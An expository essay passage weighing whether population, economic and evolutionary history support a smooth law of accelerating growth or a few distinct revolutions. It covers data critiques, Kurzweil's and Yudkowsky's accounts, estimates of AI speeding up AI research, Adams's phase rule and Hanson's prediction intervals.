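The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2023) makes the strongest case against the atlas in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years*. He argues that many of its figures are little more than guesses and that it is decades behind current research. He also objects that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a place's population from their view of its economy. This is especially a problem for Kremer's theory. If the atlas assigns more people to places and times with better technology,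 a researcher who finds that population and technology rise together has partly rediscovered an assumption built into the atlas.

Earlier population figures are less reliable. Hanson's figure of half a million people in 750,000 BCE comes from a 1984 calculation by Kenneth Weiss, which multiplies 0.28 people per square kilometre by 34.5 million square kilometres. That equals 9.7 million, not half a million. When Roodman asked about it, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. Roodman uses Deevey's older figures instead because nobody has clearly improved on them.

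Ancient output is even less certain than population. Roodman assumes that each person produced $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and earlier, so his output series for that time is just population multiplied by 400. Between the few later dates with income estimates, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. This makes average income fall from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe by making workers scarce. De Long's method does no better, implying that average income rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while the historical economist Angus Maddison later estimated a slight fall.

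A climate-modelling database roughly estimates the error in world population figures: 5% either way for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. The atlas gives 170 million people in the year 1 and 265 million in 1000. At the extremes of those error ranges, population could have halved or grown ninefold during that millennium. Von Foerster's formula gives only about 95 million for the year 1, so its typical deviation of 7% mostly measured how well it matched the estimates available in 1960.

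In reply, Roodman tested the effect of lowering all the figures in proportion to their uncertainty, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, and then of raising them in the same way. The forecast's median year stayed between 2043 and 2050. The test shows that the forecast changes little if the figures are all too high or all too low. It doesn't address errors that differ from century to century, which would change the growth rates within the farming era.

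The broad acceleration is also clear despite the bad data. Whether one million or ten million people were alive in 10,000 BCE, average population growth over the next ten thousand years was between 0.03% and 0.05% a year, compared with about 1% in the first half of the twentieth century. The data cannot establish whether growth rose smoothly between those dates or in a few jumps.

### One law or a few revolutions

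In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argues for jumps. He accepts that growth is far faster now than in ancient times, but holds that a few distinct revolutions explain the record at least as well as a continuous feedback in which larger economies grow faster. It is hard to tell these explanations apart by fitting one equation to all of history. Suppose the growth rate had been constant throughout the farming era, then constant at a higher level after industrialisation. All the large economies in the data would come from the fast period, so a regression would still show growth rising with size and give an estimate of B above zero.

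The atlas's figures, with modern estimates for 1960, allow a rough comparison with von Foerster's curve.

| Period | People at the start | Growth per year, estimates | Growth per year, von Foerster's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 million | 0.004% | 0.01% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 million | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 million | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% | 0.07% |
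| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% | 0.13% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% | 0.25% |
| 1750–1900 | 720 million | 0.54% | 0.52% |
| 1900–1960 | 1.6 billion | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The early rows support Garfinkel, because a sudden farming revolution followed by a long plateau fits them better than a smooth curve does. Growth became about 13 times faster after 5000 BCE, although the population was hardly larger than before. It then slowed by almost two thirds after the year 1, although the population was more than three times as large as a thousand years earlier. If Guinnane is right, however, these rows are too uncertain to be strong evidence for either side.

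The later rows, which have better data, support the smooth law. Growth rose in every period from 1000 to 1960 and stayed close to the curve from 1500 onwards. Much of that rise came before factories could have affected most of the world's people. A model with distinct revolutions therefore has to spread the last one over several centuries, as Hanson did when he joined his farming and industrial modes.

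### Steady growth and additive growth

Output per person in the United States has grown at about the same average rate since 1820, while the economy has become vastly larger. This is hard to reconcile with a law that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

Roodman answers that steady growth is harder to explain. In his equation, the growth rate stays constant only if B is exactly zero. Standard economic models produce steady growth by assuming that some input, such as technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Population is the most natural candidate for such an input, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and economic growth per person did not fall with it. The steady rate might therefore be a temporary departure from the longer trend.

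Roodman also considers the evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find. In his illustrative model, an exponent φ describes how the productivity of research changes as technology advances. American data suggest a value of about −3, at which doubling the level of technology cuts the gain from a given research budget to an eighth. Growth in the model still explodes unless φ is below −9. This holds only if every other input, including the number of people, grows with output. Because fertility has fallen, population no longer does, and Roodman shows that steady growth becomes possible once some inputs stop responding to output. His reply shows that economists lack a simple theory of steady growth, but it isn't evidence that growth will speed up.

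Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, challenges even the steady percentage rate. Like Jones and colleagues after him, he studies total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, and finds that it follows a straight line:

A(t + τ) = A(t) + b · τ

where A is productivity, τ is the number of years that pass and b is the constant yearly gain. If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has gained about 0.025 a year ever since. That was growth of 2.5% at first and of about 1% after sixty years. In Roodman's family of curves, additive growth corresponds to B = −1, so the percentage rate falls as productivity rises.

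Philippon tested the additive and exponential models by forecasting American productivity 20 years ahead, using only the data available at each date. Over the postwar period, the additive model's error averaged 6.9% of mean productivity and the exponential model's averaged 11.2%. Across 23 countries since 1890, the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's.

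In his account, acceleration comes entirely from rare breaks at which b increases. British output per person since 1500 has two breaks, around 1650 and 1830, and American productivity since 1890 has one, around 1930, which he links to the large-scale use of electricity. Jones and colleagues estimate that the yearly American gain, with productivity in 1890 set to 1, rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950. This acceleration is stepwise, but unlike in Hanson's account, growth within each step slows in percentage terms, and two of the three breaks fall inside what Hanson treats as a single transition to industry.

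The evidence is good since 1950 but thinner before then. Jones and colleagues found the data inconclusive up to about 1960, partly because the jump in the 1930s resembles the upward bend of an exponential. They also could not reject curves that bend upwards less than an exponential does. Investment also makes output per worker curve upwards even when productivity rises in a straight line. Philippon's result describes decades, while the smooth law describes millennia, but a defender of the law still has to explain why it has been absent from the decades with the best data.

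### Data that would separate smooth from stepwise growth

The accounts predict different changes in growth each time the economy doubles. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should rise by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Within one of Hanson's modes, it should stay the same. If productivity follows Philippon's line, its percentage growth rate should halve when its level doubles.

Part of this test has already taken place. The world economy is seven to nine times as large as in 1960, so under the smooth law its growth rate should have roughly tripled. Instead, it fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to closer to 3% since 2010. Slower population growth accounts for some of the decline, but growth in output per person has not increased either. A decade of fast growth would not restore the smooth law, because a new phase would begin in the same way. Under the law, growth would keep rising with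 each doubling of the economy, whereas in a new phase it should settle at a higher rate.

Growth rates between the revolutions are the useful measurements for the distant past. Under a smooth law, growth must have risen with population during the farming era, well before industry, whereas under a stepwise account it must have stayed roughly level. Archaeologists can estimate population from the number of radiocarbon-dated sites or the area that settlements covered, and geneticists can estimate it from ancient DNA. These methods have errors, since later sites are more likely to survive and a breeding population is smaller than the total one. But they avoid the circularity in the atlas because they do not start from anyone's opinion of how advanced an economy was.

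Comparing isolated regions would be the fairest test. Before 1492 the Americas had almost no contact with the rest of the world, so under Kremer's mechanism their growth should have depended on their own population and accelerated later than growth in Eurasia. Roodman considered this test but gave it up for lack of data. The atlas has population figures for the Americas at only seven dates between 10,000 BCE and 1500.

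## Whether one cause runs through life, language and technology

Anyone who extends a trend across several phases assumes that the cause of the earlier speed-ups will act again. A colony of bacteria and a savings account can both double at regular intervals, but nobody would use the colony's growth to predict the account's balance. If the gaps between milestones in early evolution shrank for different reasons from the gaps since the invention of printing, the older milestones are just as useless for predicting what follows computers.

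Korotayev expresses his hyperbola as a rule that when the pace of milestones doubles, that pace rises four times as fast. The rule restates the curve without explaining what causes it.

Kurzweil thinks a single cause has operated since life began. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks the cause has changed and may soon change again. Fomin's calculations suggest that the cause is human population growth.

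### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets out his law as a series of premises, which amount to the following:

1. Evolution uses the more capable methods that one stage produced to create the next stage.
2. The rate of progress therefore rises exponentially, and so do the returns, such as speed or value for money.
3. As a process becomes more cost-effective, more resources go into it, so the exponential rate itself rises.
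4. Biological evolution is a process of this kind, and technology is both another example and a continuation of it.
5. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, and a new method then lets exponential growth continue.

Kurzweil's account of computer design on the website Edge illustrates the first premise. He recalls that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. Fifty years later, a designer set some high-level parameters, and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

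He also plotted the computing speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. This is good evidence of acceleration, but it covers only one technology over one century.

The second premise does not follow from the first. Better tools make research faster, but the remaining problems may be harder. If new tools double the speed of research but the next improvement takes four times as much work, progress slows by half, even though each stage has supplied the tools for the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Kurzweil's third premise could offset this, because people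 invest more in a technology that pays. But natural selection involves no investment, so this premise has no obvious counterpart in biology.

The fifth premise is that a new method will always turn up. Kurzweil counts five methods in computing, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Four successful replacements are a reason for optimism about computing, but other technologies have run out of replacements. Airliners, for example, cruise no faster today than in the 1960s.

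### Yudkowsky's successive designers

Yudkowsky's 2008 account focuses on what produces designs, which he calls an optimisation process. This is anything that reliably finds rare, good designs among a vast number of useless ones. Randomly assembling car parts would almost never produce a vehicle, so a working car shows that such a process was at work. He distinguishes the process from its products. In biology, the process consists of mutation, selection and sexual recombination, and the products are animals such as cats and butterflies.

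For billions of years, natural selection was the only source of design, and Yudkowsky holds that its power stayed roughly constant. Adaptations still accumulated faster and faster, because each one made others possible, but they rarely improved natural selection itself. Cells, DNA and sex were the exceptions, and he thinks this is why biologists divide the history of life at those points.

Human brains became a second source of complex designs, after natural selection, once language and writing let people build on earlier inventions. A beaver, by contrast, cannot work out how to build a beehive, and what it learns is lost when it dies. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design. Yet the brain itself has barely changed since the first farmers. Writing and science help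 people think, but Yudkowsky considers their effect on the brain shallow.

An AI that could rewrite its own design would be a third designer. Its output would improve the process that produced it, which has never happened on this scale. An AI too weak to improve itself would not have this effect, but if it were strong enough, Yudkowsky expects a graph of its progress to look completely different from Earth's history so far. He therefore rejects extrapolating from past growth, as he also did in a dispute with Hanson over forecasting methods.

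His dialogue *Surprised by Brains* applies the same reasoning to the past. A sceptic argues that evolution needed millions of years to find good designs, so brains should not produce very different results. A believer replies that natural selection was only the first optimisation process and started by accident. The sceptic turns out to be wrong despite extrapolating carefully from billions of years of data.

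Human brain size supports part of this account. It roughly tripled over about three million years but has not grown in the last 100,000, so brain growth cannot explain why change sped up after farming began. However, the designer is harder to separate from its products than Yudkowsky suggests. A modern research group uses mathematics, instruments and computers to solve problems that no unaided brain could. If those tools count as part of the designer, people have been improving the designer for thousands of years, and human history fits Kurzweil's law better.

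Yudkowsky's argument also depends on self-improvement continuing to produce gains. One objection is that each step might take exponentially more work. He answered in 2008 that evolution had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and that successive gains in human intelligence had not taken exponentially more time. But *New report*, which outlines his later report on the subject, says that the pressure was probably increasing. If so, brains could have improved quickly even though each gain was harder than the last. It also says that the difficulty of improving a mind almost certainly differs between evolution, human engineers and AI. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he calls his explanation of the human brain, in which one improvement led to another, an unoriginal guess. The history of brains shows that a new designer can change the pace, but it is little help in estimating how large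 the next change would be.

### Fomin's link between people and revolutions

Fomin found that population grew about 2.8-fold from one of Panov's revolutions to the next, while the time between revolutions shrank by a similar factor. Kremer's mechanism would explain this finding.

Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, treats the two trends as closely related aspects of a single process. In his formulas, the pace of Panov's revolutions is 1.886 / (2027 − t) per year and the world population is 215 billion / (2027 − t), where t is the calendar year. Dividing the population by the pace gives about 114 billion. If the formulas describe a real link, humanity produces one revolution for about every 114 billion years of life, added up across everyone alive, regardless of population size.

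The table tests this on the revolutions since farming, using the midpoints of Panov's dates. Population figures before 1900 come from the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, with estimates for years between its dates. Later figures come from modern sources.

| Revolution | Date | World population | Rise since the previous one | Years to the next | Population × years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 8500 BCE | 4 million | – | 5,000 | 20 billion |
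| States, writing | 3500 BCE | 12 million | 3.0-fold | 2,850 | 34 billion |
| Axial Age | 650 BCE | 80 million | 6.7-fold | 1,165 | 93 billion |
| Middle Ages | 515 | 200 million | 2.5-fold | 985 | 197 billion |
| Printing | 1500 | 425 million | 2.1-fold | 335 | 142 billion |
| Steam | 1835 | 1.1 billion | 2.6-fold | 115 | 127 billion |
| Information | 1950 | 2.5 billion | 2.3-fold | 41 | 103 billion |
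| End of the communist bloc | 1991 | 5.4 billion | 2.2-fold | – | – |

On average, population rose 2.8-fold per step, as Fomin found, and the gaps between revolutions shrank 2.2-fold. From the Axial Age onwards, the last column varies by a factor of only about two, so the link holds fairly well. It fails for the first two revolutions, where the gaps were much shorter than it predicts for such small populations. The comparison depends on Panov's choice of revolutions and on population figures that are partly guesses.

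Now that population growth has slowed, the exact link between population and the pace of revolutions matters. If each revolution requires 2.8 times as many people as the last, the next one needs about 15 billion. The United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion, so there would be no next revolution. If the pace is proportional to population, 10 billion people would produce a revolution about every 11 years, with no further acceleration. Both versions gave the same results while population grew hyperbolically, so we cannot use the historical record to determine which is right. In either case, the acceleration ends unless something other than people starts producing ideas.

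### Whether life itself accelerated

Neither Fomin's link nor human culture can explain why the gaps between milestones shrank before there were people. Kurzweil's law could, but only if biological evolution accelerated. His evidence that it did is another set of chosen milestones, so measured series are more useful for testing it.

Counts of fossil genera, the groups one level above species, are one such series. The number of known marine genera rose quickly in the Cambrian and Ordovician periods, then stayed roughly level for some 200 million years. It fell sharply in the mass extinction 252 million years ago and has since climbed well above its earlier level. Korotayev and the palaeontologist Alexander Markov fitted a hyperbola to this growth. But young rocks are more plentiful and easier to study than old ones, and much of the later rise disappears when palaeontologists compare samples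 of equal size.

The palaeontologist Dale Russell found that the largest brains, relative to body size, had grown roughly exponentially over hundreds of millions of years. Hanson describes the same kind of trend, with the largest brain doubling in size every 34 million years. But exponential growth cannot match the shrinking gaps in the milestone lists. Kurzweil writes that the most advanced mammals have added about one cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years. That is linear growth, which is slower still.

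The biologist Stephen Jay Gould questioned whether such trends need a cause at all. Life began with organisms about as simple as an organism can be, so a lineage could stay as it was or become more complex, but it could hardly become simpler. Even if nothing pushed life towards complexity, and every later change was equally likely to increase or reduce it, lineages would still spread out from this lower limit. The most complex organisms alive would then tend to be more complex than those before them. Gould stressed that bacteria are still by far the most common organisms, as one would expect if most lineages had stayed near the limit.

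His argument is a good reason not to infer a general drive from the largest brain or the most complex animal. But it does not fully explain why the average size of marine animals has risen greatly since the Cambrian, which happened largely because groups with bigger bodies produced more new genera. Random spread should also slow down over time. With equal chances of a step up or down, a typical lineage ends up about 10 steps from its start after 100 steps, and about 100 steps away after 10,000. So if complexity rose faster and faster, something more than chance was involved. If it did not, there is no acceleration in biology for the law of accelerating returns to explain.

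The long, quiet stretch before animals is also a problem for the law. Between about 1.8 and 0.8 billion years ago, ocean chemistry and the carbon cycle were unusually stable, and complex cells stayed small and scarce. This is compatible with the lists of milestones, in which gaps of about a billion years are expected at that age. It is harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's explanation. The eukaryotic cell was a far more capable starting point than a bacterium, so it should have sped up what followed, yet animals took around a billion years to appear. Some changes did occur during the stretch, and red algae with several types of cell and sexual reproduction existed about a billion years ago. But many geologists attribute the delay to a shortage of oxygen or nutrients. If they are right, the timing depended more on the planet's chemistry than on the tools that life had already evolved.

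### A universe that slowed down

Korotayev extended his analysis to the universe before life and found that major transitions slowed down instead of speeding up. For a few billion years after the Big Bang, their rate was inversely proportional to the universe's age, so they came a tenth as often when the universe was ten times as old. His curve fits the data with an R² of 0.999996, and he considers it a perfect mirror image of the acceleration on Earth that began with life.

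That R² is no more impressive than those for the milestone lists, because choosing a few events for each factor of ten in the age of the universe would produce it too.

The slowdown is real, however, and appears in Kurzweil's own chronology. Atoms formed a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang, molecules a few million years later, and life billions of years after that. So patterns of matter did not become more complex at an increasing rate from the start. If one cause runs through history, it must have begun with life, perhaps with heredity, which lets later generations keep what earlier ones gained.

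The early slowdown also has a well-understood cause. The universe cooled as it expanded, and new structures formed as it passed certain temperatures. For the first tens of thousands of years, the temperature halved each time the age of the universe quadrupled, so each threshold took longer to reach than the last. Cooling and human invention are unrelated processes, but Korotayev describes both with the same equation, apart from the direction of time. This shows that processes with different causes can follow the same curve.

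### Feedback between numbers and novelty before humans

The first step of Kremer's mechanism, that more people produce more ideas, has a clear counterpart in biology. A larger population produces more mutations in each generation, including more of the rare useful ones. Sex helps combine useful mutations that arose in different individuals, much as conversation combines ideas.

Anyone can copy an idea, but a useful gene normally stays within its species, so the comparison fails here. Bacteria exchange genes more widely, and they also outnumber every other form of life. If larger populations led to greater complexity, bacteria should have produced the most complex organisms, but the animals with the largest brains have had comparatively small populations.

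Markov and Korotayev proposed a different counterpart, in which more genera make communities of species richer. Richer communities are more stable and offer more niches, so extinction falls and diversity grows faster. This feedback is plausible, and its equations resemble Kremer's. But it explains only the growth in the variety of marine animals, if that growth is real, not why language or farming appeared. Feedbacks existed before humans, but none of them is the one that links people and ideas.

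### AI that speeds up AI research

Many writers propose AI that does AI research as the cause of the next phase. This resembles Kremer's mechanism with machines in place of the extra people, so it could continue after population stops growing. Researchers can also measure it while it happens, which they couldn't do with the causes of past phases.

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, ask when this feedback would produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if companies add no more researchers or computers. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, because new ideas might become harder to find more quickly than the automated researchers improve. In their simplest model, self-sustaining acceleration requires that a 1% increase in existing technology raise the rate of new discoveries by more than 1%, which is equivalent to Roodman's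 B exceeding zero.

For AI, they reduce the question to three numbers, whose product must be greater than 1:

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

The first number is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when training a model to a given ability takes less computing. By rough estimates, efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. The third number is about 6.5, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

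The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. At this threshold, each doubling of efficiency improves AI enough to double research effort, which is just what the next doubling requires.

There is almost no direct evidence for the second number, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from a survey at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Studies had not clearly shown any benefit by February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required about a ninefold gain.

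The survey is weak evidence, partly because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, experienced programmers thought AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The staff were also answering about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Faster engineering speeds up only part of research, which also needs computing for experiments. In a METR survey of technical workers, the self-reported gain was between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

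Other errors could work in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so it could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate over those points would be 19% a point. It is reasonable to conclude that the feedback is still too weak, but the margin is smaller than the uncertainty.

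There is better evidence that the feedback is getting stronger. In a comparison by Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures come from companies that sell the models, and results may not have grown as much as use.

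Crossing the threshold might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose training involves two procedures that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that one, total efficiency would only double. Some algorithmic improvements also work only in larger training runs, so progress could stall without more computers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that even strong feedback is delayed, because researchers have to test, train and deploy each new system before it can help build the next one.

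The acceleration could also remain narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in the near term for tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, than for most economically valuable work. AI research could then speed up while world economic growth hardly changed, and neither Hanson nor Roodman would see a new phase in their data.

A laboratory could replace the survey with an experiment that measures the missing number directly. It would give randomly chosen research teams models one or two points apart and compare how much progress each team made.

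## What a handful of transitions can support

Researchers can't yet measure the feedback from AI to AI research well enough to date a new phase, so forecasters rely instead on the few past transitions. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), the American historian Henry Adams used the length of a single phase to calculate that human thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

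### Adams's square roots

Adams took the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, in which ice, water and steam are phases of one substance and the change between them is abrupt. He treated thought as a similar substance that had passed from a religious phase to a mechanical one and would next enter an electric phase, then one named after the ether, the medium that physicists of his time believed carried light.

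Under his "law of squares", the average motion of thought in each phase is the square of its motion in the previous phase. Applied to time, the rule means that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous phase's length in years.

| Phase | Length | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 years | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 years | 1900 |
| Electric | about 17.5 years | 1917 |
| Ethereal | about 4 years | 1921 |

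Adams took only the 300 years from history. He got the 90,000 by squaring 300, and his only check was that few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000 years for the age of human thought. His evidence for acceleration was that the power available to society had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. That is ten doublings in a century, which would fit ordinary exponential growth as well as it fits a law of squares.

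Even the 300-year figure depended on where Adams chose to start and end the mechanical phase. He conceded that historians could place the start anywhere within about two centuries, and he settled on 1600, the time of Galileo and Bacon. He preferred 1900 for the end, but he also considered about 1870, when the dynamo came into use. He did not work out the consequence of the earlier date, which would shorten the phase to 270 years and put the end of the ethereal phase in about 1890, nineteen years before he wrote.

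He also calculated that if the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, the ethereal phase would end in about 2025. His two dates, 1921 and 2025, therefore come from one rule and two guesses about when the mechanical phase ended. The extra century lengthens the two later phases by only about three years in total, so the forecast depends mostly on the end date he chose for the mechanical phase. He thought the difference between the two dates negligible, as it is on a scale of 90,000 years.

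The rule's prediction also depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the electric phase would end in 1905. It is also three centuries, whose square root is 1.73 centuries, so the phase would end in about 2073. A constant shrink factor avoids this problem because half of a gap is the same length in any unit.

The series also does not converge on a date. Repeated square roots approach 1, so phases of about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years would follow the four-year phase, and then endlessly many more, all longer than a year. Adams stopped at the ethereal phase because he equated thinking in terms of ether with pure mathematics and could conceive of nothing beyond that.

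He presented this as a guess, "merely for the amusement of guessing", and left the real formula to physicists. He was equally unsure what would follow, and suggested either a stationary period of indefinite length or human control of cosmic forces. Both of his dates have passed, and neither has happened.

### A prediction interval from three speed-ups

Hanson treated the three speed-ups in his preferred fit as samples from one unchanging distribution, which gave him forecasts of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next doubling time.

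Even when three samples lie close together, the fourth may fall outside their range. The usual way to allow for this is a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next sample with a stated probability. To calculate one, it helps to measure each speed-up in doublings. A 128-fold speed-up, for example, is 7 doublings (2⁷ = 128).

| Transition | Speed-up | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 152-fold | 7.25 |
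| Hunting to farming | 246-fold | 7.94 |
| Farming to industry | 144-fold | 7.17 |

The mean is 7.45 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.43. If the speed-ups in doublings follow a normal distribution, the interval is

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of draws. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the scatter of the new draw and the 1/n for the uncertainty in the mean. The multiplier t allows for estimating the scatter itself from so few cases. For a 95% interval it is 1.96 with a very large sample but 4.30 with three draws.

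The interval therefore extends 4.30 × 0.43 × 1.15, or about 2.1, doublings on either side of the mean, from 5.3 to 9.6 doublings. This is a speed-up of 40 to 760 times. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a next doubling time of between 3 days and 8 weeks. The longest doubling time is 19 times the shortest, whereas in Hanson's three samples the longest is less than twice the shortest.

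It is reasonable to leave out the size of the largest brain because it is not economic output. Two draws remain, with a mean of 7.56 and a standard deviation of 0.55. These are close to the earlier values, but t rises to 12.7 because the estimate of scatter now depends on the difference between two numbers. The interval runs from −0.9 to 16.1 doublings, so output in the next mode could double as slowly as every 12 years, which is slower than industry, or as quickly as every 49 minutes.

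A 95% interval is a demanding standard, and the two draws favour acceleration. The same calculation gives a 50% chance that the next doubling time is between 8 and 19 days, and only a 3% chance that the next mode is slower than the current one. These probabilities are valid only if the method's assumptions are correct, and they change substantially with modest changes to the inputs.

| Inputs | Speed-ups | 95% interval for the next doubling time |
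|---|---|---|
| Three modes and brain growth | 3 | 3 days to 8 weeks |
| Three modes and brain growth, but industry doubles every 15 years | 3 | 1 day to 4 years |
| Three modes and brain growth, but the population was 10,000 in 200,000 BCE, not two million BCE | 3 | 36 seconds to 1,100 years |
| Three modes without brain growth | 2 | 49 minutes to 12 years |
| Four exponentials and brain growth | 4 | 3 hours to 440 years |

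The second row uses the world economy's actual growth rate in 2000 instead of the faster rate, which the economy has never reached. The third row changes one prehistoric population estimate, which shortens the doubling time for hunting to about 22,000 years. The last row uses Hanson's other model, which supplies more draws, but the interval is far wider than in the first row because the speed-ups range from 4-fold to 270-fold. The narrow interval in the first row depends on the three-mode fit, which describes the data only slightly better than the four exponentials.

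The speed-ups are not independent either. The doubling time for hunting is used to calculate two of them, so an estimate that is too long makes the first speed-up too small and the second too large by the same factor. These errors cancel in the average, which therefore depends only on the doubling times for brain growth (34 million years) and industry (6.3 years) and the number of transitions between them, which is a matter of judgment. Counting two transitions over the same span would give a central forecast of a one-day doubling time, while counting four would give about seven weeks.

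Extrapolating from this sample also assumes that a future transition would resemble past ones enough to share their distribution, which three numbers are too few to confirm, and that another transition will happen. Every completed mode in the sample gave way to a faster one, but a mode without a successor would still be running, so it could not appear in the sample as a failure. The interval therefore estimates how fast the next mode would be if there is one.

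The same method predicts timing even less well. Hanson attributes 16 doublings to brain growth, 8.9 to hunting and 7.6 to farming. The 95% interval for the next phase, industry, runs from −12 to 33 doublings. A negative number is impossible, so the normal distribution is a poor choice, but the upper end indicates the uncertainty. Industry had produced a little over nine doublings by 2000. At the recent pace of one doubling every 23 years, the 24 more needed to reach 33 would take about 550 years.

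In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz rejected a forecast of this type because it rests on only two transitions in all of human history. He suspected that people call them "phase shifts" to convince themselves that they follow a simple law. Ege Erdil replied that we can't assume the present growth rate will last forever either, and that any forecast of future transitions needs some model. Erdil is right that "no change" is also a forecast. His answer is a good reason to take a new growth mode seriously, but not to trust a figure in weeks.

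### The dispute over the outside view

An outside view is a forecast based on the record of similar past cases instead of the details of the present one. A family planning a new kitchen, for example, would estimate the time from how long their neighbours' kitchens took, rather than add up the time for each job. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that adding such evidence makes forecasts more accurate, and Roodman notes that project managers have since adopted the idea. Hanson's forecast is an outside view based on past changes of growth mode.

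In the email exchange *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) had already objected to this use of the method. He argued that an outside view needs cases that are almost independent and drawn from the same distribution, and that analogies do not qualify because people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson replied that the article under discussion set no such requirement. Another message records an argument over whether the cases could be all the times when somebody predicted an event and claimed that nothing else was like it. Yudkowsky called that choice biased and asked why one should not equally use predictions by people whose names end in N. He thought a real outside view meant finding out what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing.

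Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, and they agreed on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Hanson listed, as one of their shared beliefs, that long-term historical trends are suggestive of future events, though not strongly so. They disagreed most about how likely a single AI was to go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

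Hanson mainly argued that a theory should first succeed on cases whose outcome we know. When he met Yudkowsky in Oxford, he had suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory matched past growth rates, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had never thought of this. In a comment on *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Hanson said that the concepts he relied on came mostly from research on economic growth. Economists had applied those concepts to many events, while Yudkowsky had developed his own concepts, which few others had used. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far* summarises a post from the same debate as advice to avoid new abstractions that deal only with distant things.

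Hanson's own test case was Doug Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools. If mutually improving tools could produce runaway growth, his team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Instead, by Hanson's account, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. His explanation is that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

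Yudkowsky replied that the difference lies in how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement, and that this explains why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's case is good evidence against the general idea that better tools lead to runaway growth, but weaker evidence about machines that design their successors, because his tools did not change his engineers' brains.

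Yudkowsky thinks the right forecasting method depends on the problem. Detailed calculation works even for something new if every part behaves predictably, as with a Moon rocket. The outside view works better when there are many similar cases and planners are usually too optimistic. But he thinks both methods fail when the underlying causes change, and that we can then only reason about causes and draw loose conclusions about direction. He calls this the weak inside view. It would support the claim that engineers who think a million times faster should make faster progress, but not an estimate of the new doubling time.

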